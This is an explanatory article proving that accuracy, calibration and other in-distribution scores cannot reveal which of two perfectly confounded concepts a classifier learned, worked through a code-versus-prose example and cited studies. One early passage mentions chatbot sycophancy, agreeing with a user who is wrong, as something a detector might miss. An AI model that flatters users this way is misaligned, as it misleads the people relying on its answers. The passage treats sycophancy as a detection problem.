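# Why in-distribution calibration cannot reveal which of two perfectly confounded concepts a classifier adopted

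## What are perfectly confounded concepts, and what does calibration measure?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers are now built with machine learning. Developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. Often more than one rule would produce that match. Two properties are perfectly confounded when every input that the training data could contain has both or neither, so a program that responds to either one gets the examples right. Developers usually judge the finished classifier by its accuracy and its calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. On data from the same source as the training examples, neither measure can show which property the classifier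 responds to.

Suppose a team needs a classifier that separates computer code from prose. In its training data, every passage containing code is in Spanish and every passage of prose is in English. Content (code or prose) and language (Spanish or English) can combine in four ways, but the training data include only two of them.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | training passages, label "code" | empty in training |
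| Prose | empty in training | training passages, label "prose" |

A classifier that responds to the presence of code handles both filled cells correctly, and so does one that responds to Spanish. They disagree on the empty cells. Given a program with English comments, the code-based classifier answers "code" and the language-based one answers "prose"; given a Spanish newspaper article, their answers are reversed. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, which is the source of this example, reports that language models trained on this mixture sorted new passages by language. The post also describes less artificial cases. For example, a developer may want to detect sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong) but have only examples in which the user was openly seeking approval. The resulting detector might respond to approval-seeking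 users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else.

Some notation makes the situation exact. A concept is a function that assigns 1 or 0 to each possible input. The intended concept $g$ is the property that the designers want the classifier to respond to: here $g(x)=1$ if passage $x$ contains code. The spurious concept $h$ is another property that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the designers meant: here $h(x)=1$ if $x$ is in Spanish. The training distribution $P$ is the process that generates the training examples, viewed as a probability distribution over inputs and labels. Its support is the set of inputs it can produce, which for text is simply every passage with a probability above zero. An input on which the concepts give different answers, $g(x)\neq h(x)$, is a conflict input; papers also use the terms "off-diagonal" and "cross type", after the grid. The two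 concepts are perfectly confounded on $P$ when

$$g(x)=h(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the support of } P,$$

or, put differently, when $P$ produces no conflict inputs at all. A correlation of 99 per cent does not qualify.

Nothing in the data marks language as the "spurious" property, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out that researchers often use the term without a formal definition. One definition it discusses, from Gardner and colleagues, is purely statistical: a feature has a spurious correlation with the label whenever knowing the feature changes the odds of the label. If we treat both concepts as features of the text, both are spurious under this definition, since each determines the label completely. An older tradition reserves the word for correlations without a direct causal explanation. The view that best suits this problem comes from Mucsányi, Kirchhof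 and colleagues (2023), who write in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that people always define the task and the data do not contain it. A team that wanted a language detector could use the same passages with the same labels, and for that team the presence of code would be the spurious concept.

Considering only two concepts is also a simplification, though two are enough to show the difficulty, and more make it worse. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes images that show a handwritten zero above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two candidate features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also distinguish the two classes, so the images contain hundreds of candidates. Spanish code likewise differs from English prose in accents, brackets and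 line lengths too.

### Where the concepts agree

"The concepts agree on the data" can mean three things of very different strength.

In the weakest case, the two concepts agree only on the finite training sample. Suppose one passage in a thousand from the team's source is a conflict input. A training set of 1,000 passages then has about a 37 per cent chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of containing none. If it contains none, the concepts agree on every training example, although they are not perfectly confounded on $P$. A fresh sample of 10,000 passages from the same source would contain about ten conflict inputs, and someone could check how the classifier handles them. Mucsányi and colleagues frame their definition at this level. They call a setting underspecified when several features each permit 100 per cent accuracy on the training set, and they speak of misspecification when the model learns the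 wrong one. Their definition assumes the network has enough capacity to learn any of the candidates.

Perfect confounding requires the two concepts to agree on the whole training distribution $P$, not just on the training set, so more data from the same source don't help distinguish them. Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, which they draw from $P$ but don't use for training. This guards against a classifier that has merely memorised its examples, but the held-out set has the same two empty cells as the training set. "In-distribution" covers any score computed on data from $P$, including held-out data.

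D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, built their account around held-out performance. Their object of study is the whole pipeline, meaning the model design, the training data and the test procedure together. For a classifier $f$ and a loss $\ell$ that penalises bad outputs, the risk is the expected loss on the training distribution,

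$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

and a pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different classifiers with nearly the same risk. Developers see only the risk, so which of these classifiers they end up with depends on choices that nobody regards as important, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. The team tested this on production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. It trained each system several times with such details changed, confirmed that held-out performance stayed level, and then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. Results on the stress tests varied from one trained model to the next in all of these applications.

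D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from an older explanation of such failures, in which the spurious feature improves the in-distribution score. For example, one skin cancer network relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. A doctor's judgement may draw on information missing from the photograph, so a network that ignored the ink would score worse on the training distribution. In the grid above, language has no such advantage over code, because the training data lack the cases that would separate the two. D'Amour and colleagues connect this defect to a failure of positivity, the condition in causal inference that every relevant combination of factors has a nonzero probability of occurring. Perfect confounding is the extreme case. Their definition requires only similar risk, whereas a code-based and a language-based classifier that assign the same probabilities have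 exactly equal risk, as the next section proves.

If the finished classifier only ever receives Spanish code and English prose, it makes no practical difference which concept it follows. But perfect confounding on $P$ doesn't guarantee that deployment inputs will be limited to these, and even a correlation that has held for centuries can break. Armstrong's *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the term "model splintering" for when concepts from one model of the world break down in another. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, gives the definition of death as an example. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which worked because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always followed. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and start another. A police robot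 using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing patients who were alive and walking the next day. On this account, most human concepts stand for bundles of features that happen to occur together, and only mathematical concepts are safe from splintering.

Splintering and underspecification overlap but are different problems. For code and prose, the designers know what they want on a conflict input, but their data do not express it. When a concept like death splinters, the people who use it may have to decide what it should now cover. Evidence about a classifier can help with the first problem but not the second, so in what follows $g$ has a definite answer on every input.

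### Confidence, calibration and three scores

Most classifiers output a number along with the category. Let $p(x)$ be the probability the classifier outputs for "code", and let $y$ be the true label, 1 for code and 0 for prose. The verdict is "code" if $p(x)$ is at least 0.5. The confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to its verdict, $c(x)=\max(p(x),\,1-p(x))$, so a probability of 0.1 for code means a confidence of 0.9 in prose. The simplest classifier that follows a concept outputs only two probabilities, such as 0.99 if the concept is present and 0.01 if it is absent. The classifier's confidence map is the rule that turns the concept's value into $p(x)$.

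A classifier is perfectly calibrated on $P$ when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies,

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid p(X)=q)=q\quad\text{for every value } q \text{ that it states.}$$

If a classifier is calibrated, nine in ten of the passages to which it gives a 0.9 probability of being code are code. Many papers use a variant in which nine in ten of the verdicts with confidence 0.9 are correct. With two categories, a classifier that meets the first condition also meets the second. It can meet the second without meeting the first, because overstated probabilities for code can cancel out understated ones for prose.

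Real classifiers rarely state exactly the same number twice, so measuring calibration requires some grouping. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits to Naeini and colleagues in 2015. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|,$$

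where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Here are ten invented predictions from a classifier of middling quality.

| Passage | True label | $p$ for "code" | Verdict | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | code | 0.9 | code | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | code | 0.9 | code | 0.9 | yes |
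| 3 | prose | 0.1 | prose | 0.9 | yes |
| 4 | prose | 0.1 | prose | 0.9 | yes |
| 5 | code | 0.7 | code | 0.7 | yes |
| 6 | code | 0.7 | code | 0.7 | yes |
| 7 | prose | 0.3 | prose | 0.7 | yes |
| 8 | prose | 0.7 | code | 0.7 | no |
| 9 | code | 0.6 | code | 0.6 | yes |
| 10 | prose | 0.6 | code | 0.6 | no |

Four verdicts have confidence 0.9 and all four are right, a gap of 0.1. Of the four at 0.7, three are right, which is an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.05. One of the two at 0.6 is right, a gap of 0.1. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives

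$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.4\times0.1+0.4\times0.05+0.2\times0.1=0.08.$$

The calculation uses the stated probabilities and the labels. The language of the passage does not enter into it.

Two other scores are common. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the label, and the log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label:

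$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{LogLoss}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

They come to 0.132 and 0.412 for the table, and lower is better for both. (Some authors sum the squared errors over both categories, which doubles the Brier score.) Both are strictly proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability for each input.

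ECE lacks that property, and Mucsányi and colleagues show how easy it is to game. Eight of the ten verdicts in the table are right, so replacing every confidence with 0.8 lowers the ECE from 0.08 to zero without changing any verdict. But the probabilities become less informative, because the four safest verdicts now have the same confidence as the two coin-flips, and the Brier score worsens from 0.132 to 0.160. An ECE near zero is therefore necessary but not sufficient for truthful probabilities, since ECE only measures averages over groups of inputs.

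### Why good calibration passes for trustworthiness

Calibration is useful because a hospital or a content moderator can act on calibrated probabilities, for example by letting the software settle the cases above 0.95 and sending the rest to a person. This arrangement fails if the classifier is overconfident, which has been a familiar fault of neural networks since *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that their calibration had been getting worse even as their error rates fell. A low ECE therefore looks like an achievement, and it can be mistaken for a sign that the network has learned its task properly. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) disputes what it calls the conventional view, that well-calibrated models are reliable and robust, on the evidence of language models that rely on shortcuts.

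A calibration score can have little to do with the rule behind a classifier's verdicts, as the most popular way of improving the score shows. Temperature scaling, which the 2017 paper recommended, divides the network's raw outputs for all categories by a single positive number before the network converts them into probabilities. Developers choose that number using held-out data. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted* (2026) applied temperature scaling to an eight-billion-parameter language model on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the ECE fell from 0.286 to 0.053. The model still gave the same verdict on every pair of sentences, because dividing all the outputs by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

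## Why do both concepts get the same score on every in-distribution metric?

Temperature scaling can change a classifier's calibration score without changing its rule, and two classifiers with different rules can have the same score. If two concepts are perfectly confounded, a classifier that adopted one has the same score on every in-distribution metric as a classifier that adopted the other, provided that both use the same confidence map.

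### The proof

Write the shared confidence map as $m$, with the value $m(1)$ for a concept that is present and $m(0)$ for one that is absent. The code-based classifier states $p_g(x)=m(g(x))$ and the language-based one states $p_h(x)=m(h(x))$. For any passage $x$ in the support of $P$, perfect confounding means that $g(x)=h(x)$, and therefore

$$p_g(x)=m(g(x))=m(h(x))=p_h(x).$$

Both classifiers state $m(1)$ for a Spanish program and $m(0)$ for an English essay, and the training distribution produces nothing else. Now draw a passage $X$ and its label $Y$ from $P$. The two stated probabilities are the same number whichever passage comes up, so

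$$(X,\,p_g(X),\,Y)=(X,\,p_h(X),\,Y),$$

and the two triples have the same joint distribution. An in-distribution metric is a recipe for computing a number from such triples, and the same triples give the same number. The argument doesn't depend on how either classifier works inside. It doesn't depend on the labels either, which may be noisy or plain wrong.

The two classifiers get the same accuracy, ECE, Brier score and log loss. They also get the same AUROC and conformal coverage, which developers often report alongside those metrics. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen code passage gets a higher probability of being code than a randomly chosen prose passage, with ties counting as half. Conformal prediction replaces the single verdict with a set of labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per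 cent, and coverage is the rate at which the sets do contain it. To build these sets, developers record how much probability the classifier gave to the true label of each held-out example and choose a cut-off from the results. Those probabilities are the same for both classifiers, so the cut-off, sets and coverage are too.

Scoring in-distribution subgroups separately would not distinguish the two classifiers. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many subgroups of inputs. It guards against cases like a disease predictor that is calibrated overall but wrong for patients with a rare medical history. But whether a passage belongs to a subgroup depends only on $x$, which is part of the triple, so the two classifiers have equal scores in every subgroup that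 $P$ can produce. Scores on English code would differ, but $P$ produces no English code.

Ordinary calibration scores use only the stated probability and the label, not the input. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes sample access, where an evaluator has all three, from prediction-only access, where the evaluator has just the probability and the label. All the notions of calibration that Błasiok and colleagues know of need no more than prediction-only access, as do the common loss functions. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) treats this as a property of the definition itself, since one can determine whether a predictor is calibrated without knowing which input each prediction belongs to.

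A small example from Błasiok and colleagues shows that two predictors can give opposite extreme predictions on every input and still get the same calibration scores. The inputs 0 and 1 are equally common, and the label is a coin flip for both. One predictor outputs the probability $x$ and the other outputs $1-x$. Each outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the label is a coin flip in either case. Their prediction-label pairs therefore have identical distributions, which makes every calibration score the same for both.

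An evaluator who sees the inputs would be able to tell those two predictors apart. Błasiok and colleagues define the true distance from calibration as the smallest average change in the stated probabilities that would make a predictor perfectly calibrated, and *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) restates their result that predictions and labels alone do not determine this distance. However, sample access does not help distinguish the code-based and language-based classifiers, because their triples of input, prediction and label are identical, and so is their true distance from calibration.

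### Larger test sets

A larger test set would not reveal which concept the classifier adopted. Suppose an evaluator collects $n$ triples by running an unknown classifier on $n$ independent passages from $P$. Each triple has the same distribution under either concept, so the whole sample does too, for any $n$.

Statisticians have a general bound for such situations. Consider any test that takes the data and answers "code-based" or "language-based". Let $\alpha$ be the probability that it calls a code-based classifier language-based, and $\beta$ the probability of the reverse mistake. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, start from the inequality

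$$\alpha+\beta\;\ge\;1-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu,\nu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the distributions of the data under the two hypotheses. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\nu$ give to any single event. Here the distributions are identical, the distance is zero, and the error rates sum to at least 1. A coin toss that ignores the data already achieves this, with $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac12$. At the other extreme, as the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explains, a test can avoid both errors only if the two distributions have essentially disjoint support, which would mean that no data set could arise under both hypotheses.

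Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. The evaluator's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses, and this ratio is exactly 1. Someone who begins 70 per cent sure that the network learned language will still be 70 per cent sure after a million held-out passages. Their best strategy is to answer "language-based" every time, which is right with probability 0.7. The initial 70 per cent may be well founded, since it can draw on knowledge of how networks learn.

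In practice the evaluator doesn't know the confidence map in advance, so each hypothesis is a set of distributions. Larsson and colleagues study hypotheses of this kind and call a test nontrivial if its worst-case rate of correct detection exceeds its worst-case rate of false alarms. If the same maps are available to a code-based classifier and a language-based one, the two sets contain the same distributions and no nontrivial test exists.

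The evaluator could infer more by assuming that the two kinds of classifier tend to have different maps. Suppose that 80 per cent of language-based networks end up with confidences above 0.98, against 40 per cent of code-based ones. If the evaluator starts from even odds, observing a confidence of 0.99 would raise the probability of "language-based" to $0.8/(0.8+0.4)$, or two thirds. To estimate those percentages, however, the evaluator would need earlier networks whose concepts someone had already established by other means.

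Held-out data can help when the concepts agree only on the training sample. In the earlier example, one passage in a thousand from the team's source was a conflict input, and the training set of 1,000 happened to contain none. The two classifiers assign different probabilities to a conflict input, so the total variation distance for $n$ fresh passages equals the chance that at least one of them is such an input. The smallest possible sum of the error rates is therefore $0.999^n$, which is 0.37 for 1,000 passages and about 0.00005 for 10,000. A simple test achieves this minimum by checking the classifier's output on a conflict input if there is one and making a fixed guess otherwise. The evaluator has to examine the conflict inputs separately, because ten passages in 10,000 barely change an overall score.

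### Many solutions to one training problem

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, prove a related result about a network's weight settings. Their images vary in properties such as colour and shape, each with $L$ categories. The training set is the diagonal of the grid of combinations, so colour 1 always comes with shape 1, colour 2 with shape 2, and so on, and the label is the shared number. A weight setting is a solution for a data set if its loss on that data set is zero.

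The proof starts from the fact that the loss on a data set is the average of the losses on its cells. Losses are never negative, so the average is zero only if the loss in every cell is zero. Each additional cell can therefore only remove solutions. A solution to the colour task must be right on all $L^2$ cells when the labels follow colour, and a solution to the shape task must be right on all of them when the labels follow shape. Both kinds are right on the diagonal, where the two labellings agree. Writing $\Theta$ for a set of solutions, Corollary 3 of the paper states

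$$\Theta_{\text{colour}}\subset\Theta_{\text{diag}},\qquad \Theta_{\text{shape}}\subset\Theta_{\text{diag}},\qquad \Theta_{\text{colour}}\cap\Theta_{\text{shape}}=\emptyset.$$

No classifier can belong to both groups, because a function cannot give two different answers to the same off-diagonal image. For code and prose, the code-based and language-based classifiers all solve the training problem, but a classifier in both groups would have to label a Spanish newspaper article both "prose" and "code".

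Some rules that fit the diagonal follow neither concept alone. The code-and-prose grid has two empty cells, and a classifier can answer either way in each, so there are four possible rules. One follows content and one follows language. A third answers "code" only if a passage is both code and Spanish, and the fourth answers "code" if it is either. All four are perfect on the training distribution, and if they share a confidence map, they get equal scores by the proof above. The number of rules grows quickly with the grid. With three colours and three shapes there are six empty cells and $3^6=729$ rules, of which one follows colour and one follows shape.

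Since the log loss never reaches zero, Scimeca and colleagues count a network as a solution if its loss is below a small threshold $\varepsilon$. The first two statements then hold only approximately. A network with an average loss of $\varepsilon$ over the four cells of our grid could have all of that loss in the two training cells, where the average would be $2\varepsilon$.

The best-known statement of the claim about held-out data also uses a threshold. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) define the $\varepsilon$-optimal set as all functions with a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ on the source (training) distribution. They write that predictions on source data, including a held-out validation set, "cannot be used to distinguish between different near-optimal functions". In their example, a classifier is trained on cows on grass and camels on sand, and one labelled picture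 of a cow in the desert would show which function is right.

They explain this by saying that any two near-optimal functions make nearly identical predictions on the source data, which is an approximation. If the risk is the error rate and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, two members of the set may disagree on up to 2 per cent of source inputs, or 200 in a test set of 10,000, and those 200 predictions distinguish the two functions. The statement is exact for classifiers whose outputs are identical everywhere on the support, which is the case the proof covers. The proof also applies when labels are so noisy that no function has a risk near zero.

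This affects model selection, where a team trains several networks and keeps the one with the best validation score. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, argue that without further assumptions, these scores do not indicate how well a network will perform on data from a different distribution. In their example, photographs show birds in nature and cars in cities, and someone has to specify that the labels refer to the objects rather than the backgrounds. Mucsányi and colleagues likewise see no guarantee that anyone can recover the right cue from inputs and labels alone.

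### What the calibration score measures

The proof requires the two classifiers to have the same confidence map. Classifiers with different confidence maps can differ in calibration, even if they use the same concept. The table gives in-distribution scores for three confidence maps, first with correct labels and then with 10 per cent symmetric label noise, where each label has a one-in-ten chance of being flipped regardless of the passage. Each row applies to both the code-based and the language-based classifier.

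| Confidence map | Label noise | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | none | 100% | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | none | 100% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | none | 100% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 10% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.130 | 0.441 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.470 |

In the first row, every verdict is right and every confidence is 0.7, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.30. In the fifth row, nine verdicts in ten match the noisy label and every confidence is 0.9, so calibration is perfect. The scores differ because the map or the noise changes. A code-based classifier with the map 0.7/0.3 has a much worse ECE than a language-based one with 0.99/0.01, so a team that picked the classifier with the lower ECE would choose the wrong concept. If the maps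 were swapped, the same procedure would choose the right one.

Gopalan and Hu's survey describes calibration in a way that helps explain the fifth row. It compares the real world with a simulated one in which the classifier's stated probabilities are the truth, so that a passage with a stated 0.9 gets the label "code" nine times in ten. The classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs of probability and label have the same distribution in both worlds. Here a simulation based on code and one based on Spanish both match the real data and each other.

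With correct labels, the ECE of these classifiers approaches zero only as their stated probabilities approach 1 and 0. A classifier therefore scores best on calibration when it is nearly certain, whichever concept it uses. Training by log loss also pushes the probabilities toward 1 and 0. If $z$ is the network's raw output and $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the stated probability of code, the loss on a code passage is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)$. The size of the slope falls from 0.3 at $p=0.7$ to 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so a network that has become confident by using language gets almost no further training signal to learn about code.

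*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes this process in classifiers that learn to predict the label directly from the input. These classifiers use the spurious feature to fit most examples correctly and confidently. The loss on those examples then flattens, and little remains to push the classifiers towards the intended feature. The data in that account still include a minority of examples on which the spurious feature fails. Perfectly confounded data contain no such examples, so there are no remaining errors to correct.

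The confidence then carries over to inputs where it is unwarranted. Suppose that all four cells of the grid become equally common after deployment and the labels are correct. The language-based classifier with the map 0.99/0.01 is right half the time, so its ECE is 0.49. The code-based classifier with the same map still has an ECE of 0.01. With the cautious map 0.7/0.3, the order reverses, and the language-based classifier has an ECE of 0.20 while the code-based one has 0.30. This happens because a confidence of 0.7 is closer to an accuracy of 50 per cent than to one of 100 per cent. The Brier score still ranks the two correctly, at 0.29 for the language-based classifier and 0.09 for the code-based one. A lower ECE therefore does not always mean that a classifier adopted the right concept, even when the test set includes conflict inputs.

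A constant forecast can have an ECE of zero, so a low ECE doesn't show that a classifier has learned either concept. Błasiok and colleagues use such a forecast, on two inputs, to show that a small change in the forecast can also change the ECE sharply. Suppose that half the training passages are code and a classifier outputs 0.5 for every passage. If it begins to respond slightly to either code or Spanish, and outputs 0.51 for the code passages and 0.49 for the rest, its accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent while its ECE rises from zero to 0.49. The Brier score improves slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24.

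### When a concept is hard to see

The strongest objection to the proof is that a real network's output varies with the strength of the evidence for a concept, rather than taking one of two values. A code-based network may be less confident about a Spanish tutorial with one line of code than about a long program. A language-based network would be confident about the tutorial because the text is clearly Spanish throughout. The two networks then classify the tutorial the same way but with different confidence, so their outputs no longer coincide on the support, as the proof requires.

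The objection is correct. To see what follows from it, suppose that six kinds of passage are equally common in training and that the two networks assign these probabilities to "code".

| Kind of passage | Label | Code-based | Language-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long program, Spanish comments throughout | code | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Spanish tutorial with one line of code | code | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Long program with one short Spanish comment | code | 0.95 | 0.65 |
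| Plain English essay | prose | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| English essay full of brackets and semicolons | prose | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| English essay with many Spanish names | prose | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The networks differ on four of the six kinds, and anyone who read the table could work out which network follows which concept. The summary scores hide this. Each network has a confidence of 0.95 on two thirds of the passages and 0.65 on the other third, and each is always right. The ECE is therefore

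$$\tfrac23\times0.05+\tfrac13\times0.35=0.15$$

for both. The Brier score is 0.0425 for both, the log loss is 0.178 and the AUROC is 1. The tutorial and the program with the short comment end up in the same confidence bin, at 0.65, for different networks. Once the passages are out of the picture, the two bins look the same.

In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study a related loss, the grouping loss, which reflects how much the true probabilities vary among inputs with the same stated probability. In their example, a calibrated program gives a group of patients a 0.6 probability of cancer, and 60 per cent of them have it, but the group might consist of some patients who all have cancer and others of whom a fifth do. Calibration does not detect this difference because the errors cancel. A proper score such as the Brier score is the sum of the grouping loss,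 the calibration loss and the irreducible randomness of the labels.

The grouping loss, which can detect errors that calibration misses, is zero for both networks in distribution. Every passage that the code-based network scores at 0.65 is code, so its true probability is 1. The same holds for the language-based network. The grouping loss becomes informative only when conflict inputs appear. Suppose all four cells of the grid are equally common, and a language-based classifier gives 0.99 to Spanish text and 0.01 to the rest. Spanish programs and Spanish articles then both get 0.99, although their true probabilities are 1 and 0, and the grouping loss is 0.25 on the Brier scale.

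Separate calibration scores for the right subgroups would reveal the pattern without any conflict inputs. On the third and sixth kinds of passage, where the language is least clear, the code-based network has an ECE of 0.05 and the language-based one has an ECE of 0.35. Where the code is least clear, these values are reversed. This doesn't contradict the earlier point about multicalibration, which applied to classifiers with identical outputs. But choosing these subgroups requires someone to rate how visible each concept is in each passage, and a team that can do that already suspects which two concepts are confounded.

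Such differences also disappear if the team recalibrates its network. Recalibration replaces each stated probability $v$ with the frequency of code among held-out passages that received it,

$$\kappa(v)=\Pr(Y=1\mid p(X)=v).$$

Apart from sampling error, the result is perfectly calibrated on $P$ because each new probability is an observed frequency. In the example, 0.65 and 0.95 both become 1, and 0.35 and 0.05 both become 0, so the ECE falls to zero under either concept. The two networks now output the same probability for every training passage, so the proof applies to them. Temperature scaling has nearly the same effect. If the team divides the raw outputs by 0.1, a probability of 0.65 becomes 0.998, and the ECE of both networks drops below 0.001.

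Real data need not be symmetrical like the example. Suppose that code is hard to see in 30 per cent of passages and language in only 5 per cent, with the same confidences as before. The ECE is then 0.14 for the code-based network and 0.065 for the language-based one, so the scores do differ. But to infer the concept from a score of 0.14, an evaluator would have to know how confidence depends on visibility in each kind of network. A language-based network whose confidence is 0.87 where the language is easy to see and 0.67 where it is hard to see also has an ECE of 0.14.

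An evaluator who examines the raw outputs passage by passage can do better than any summary score, on two conditions. First, the visibility of the two concepts must vary separately. If programs with little code always had little Spanish to the same degree, $g$ and $h$ would agree as graded quantities, and the proof would still hold with those quantities in place of ones and zeros. Second, the evaluator must rule out other reasons for low confidence. A passage with one line of code may be short, and a language-based network might give it low confidence because it contains few words.

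There is some evidence that a classifier's confidence follows the concept it uses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses networks trained on data in which the spurious feature is common and stronger than the intended one, such as pictures of land birds mostly on land backgrounds. It finds that the loss on an individual example varies with the spurious attribute, regardless of how strong the intended feature is. Log loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the example's label, so confidence varies with the spurious attribute too. The training data were not perfectly confounded, though, so the spurious attribute varied within each class. Under perfect confounding, only its visibility can vary within a class, so any pattern in the losses would have to come from that.

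## Which concept do trained networks adopt, and do their scores show it?

Suppose the classifier in the code-and-prose example has learned to classify by language. It gives Spanish text a 0.99 probability of being code and English text a 0.01 probability. On the training distribution, its accuracy is 100 per cent and its ECE is 0.01. After deployment, 30 per cent of its inputs are conflict inputs, such as English programs and Spanish newspaper articles. It gets all of these wrong and everything else right, always with a confidence of 0.99. Its accuracy falls to 70 per cent and its ECE rises to 0.29, the gap between 0.99 and 0.70. A classifier that had learned to detect code and assigned the same two probabilities would still have an accuracy of 100 per cent and an ECE of 0.01.

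Write $\pi$ for the share of conflict inputs and $c$ for the confidence. If the labels are correct, a classifier that follows the wrong concept has an accuracy of $1-\pi$ and

$$\mathrm{ECE}=|(1-\pi)-c|.$$

The table gives its scores for $c=0.99$. The code-based classifier has an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.0001 in every row.

| Conflict inputs | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
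| none | 100% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 99% | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 2% | 98% | 0.01 | 0.0197 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.294 |

When 1 per cent of inputs are conflict inputs, the language-based classifier is perfectly calibrated and has a lower ECE than the code-based one. On the training distribution it was always right but had a confidence of 0.99, so its errors on the conflict inputs bring its accuracy down to match its confidence. Its ECE exceeds the training value only when conflict inputs make up more than 2 per cent, but its Brier score is already about a hundred times the training value at 1 per cent. A team that monitors only the ECE after deployment could therefore miss the first conflict inputs.

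Recalibrating on deployment data would hide even the larger failure. When 30 per cent of inputs are conflict inputs, replacing every confidence of 0.99 with 0.70 brings the ECE to zero, but the classifier still gets 30 per cent of its inputs wrong.

These figures assume that the classifier is as confident on conflict inputs as on its training data. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, give a reason to expect this. They study disease classifiers that rely on a shortcut, a spurious feature that is easy to learn. They argue that ordinary training calibrates such a classifier to how common the disease was in each shortcut group of the training data. In the code-and-prose data, the two groups are Spanish and English text. Every Spanish passage is code, so the classifier learns to be nearly certain that any Spanish text is code.

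### Image networks

The proof that both concepts get the same in-distribution scores does not establish which one a network will adopt. Scimeca and colleagues investigated this in 2021 with small image networks and the diagonal training sets from the previous section. Their main data set, DSprites, shows simple shapes on a black background. Colour, shape, scale and orientation each had three values, and all four were perfectly confounded in the training images. They trained a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points.

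To find out which cue a network had adopted, they tested it on every combination of values and scored the same answers once for each cue. Suppose that each cue has $L$ values and that $v_k(x)$ is the value of cue $k$ in image $x$. The score for cue $k$ is

$$\mathrm{score}_k=\Pr\bigl[f(X)=v_k(X)\bigr],$$

where $f(X)$ is the network's answer to a test image $X$ and all combinations of values are equally likely. A network that always follows colour scores 100 per cent for colour. For shape it scores $1/L$, or one third here, because a third of all combinations happen to have matching colour and shape numbers.

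All three architectures scored near 100 per cent for colour. The feed-forward network and the vision transformer scored about 33.3 per cent for every other cue, which is what total reliance on colour would produce. ResNet20 also responded to scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little between starting points. When the team left colour out of the confounded cues, scale became the dominant cue.

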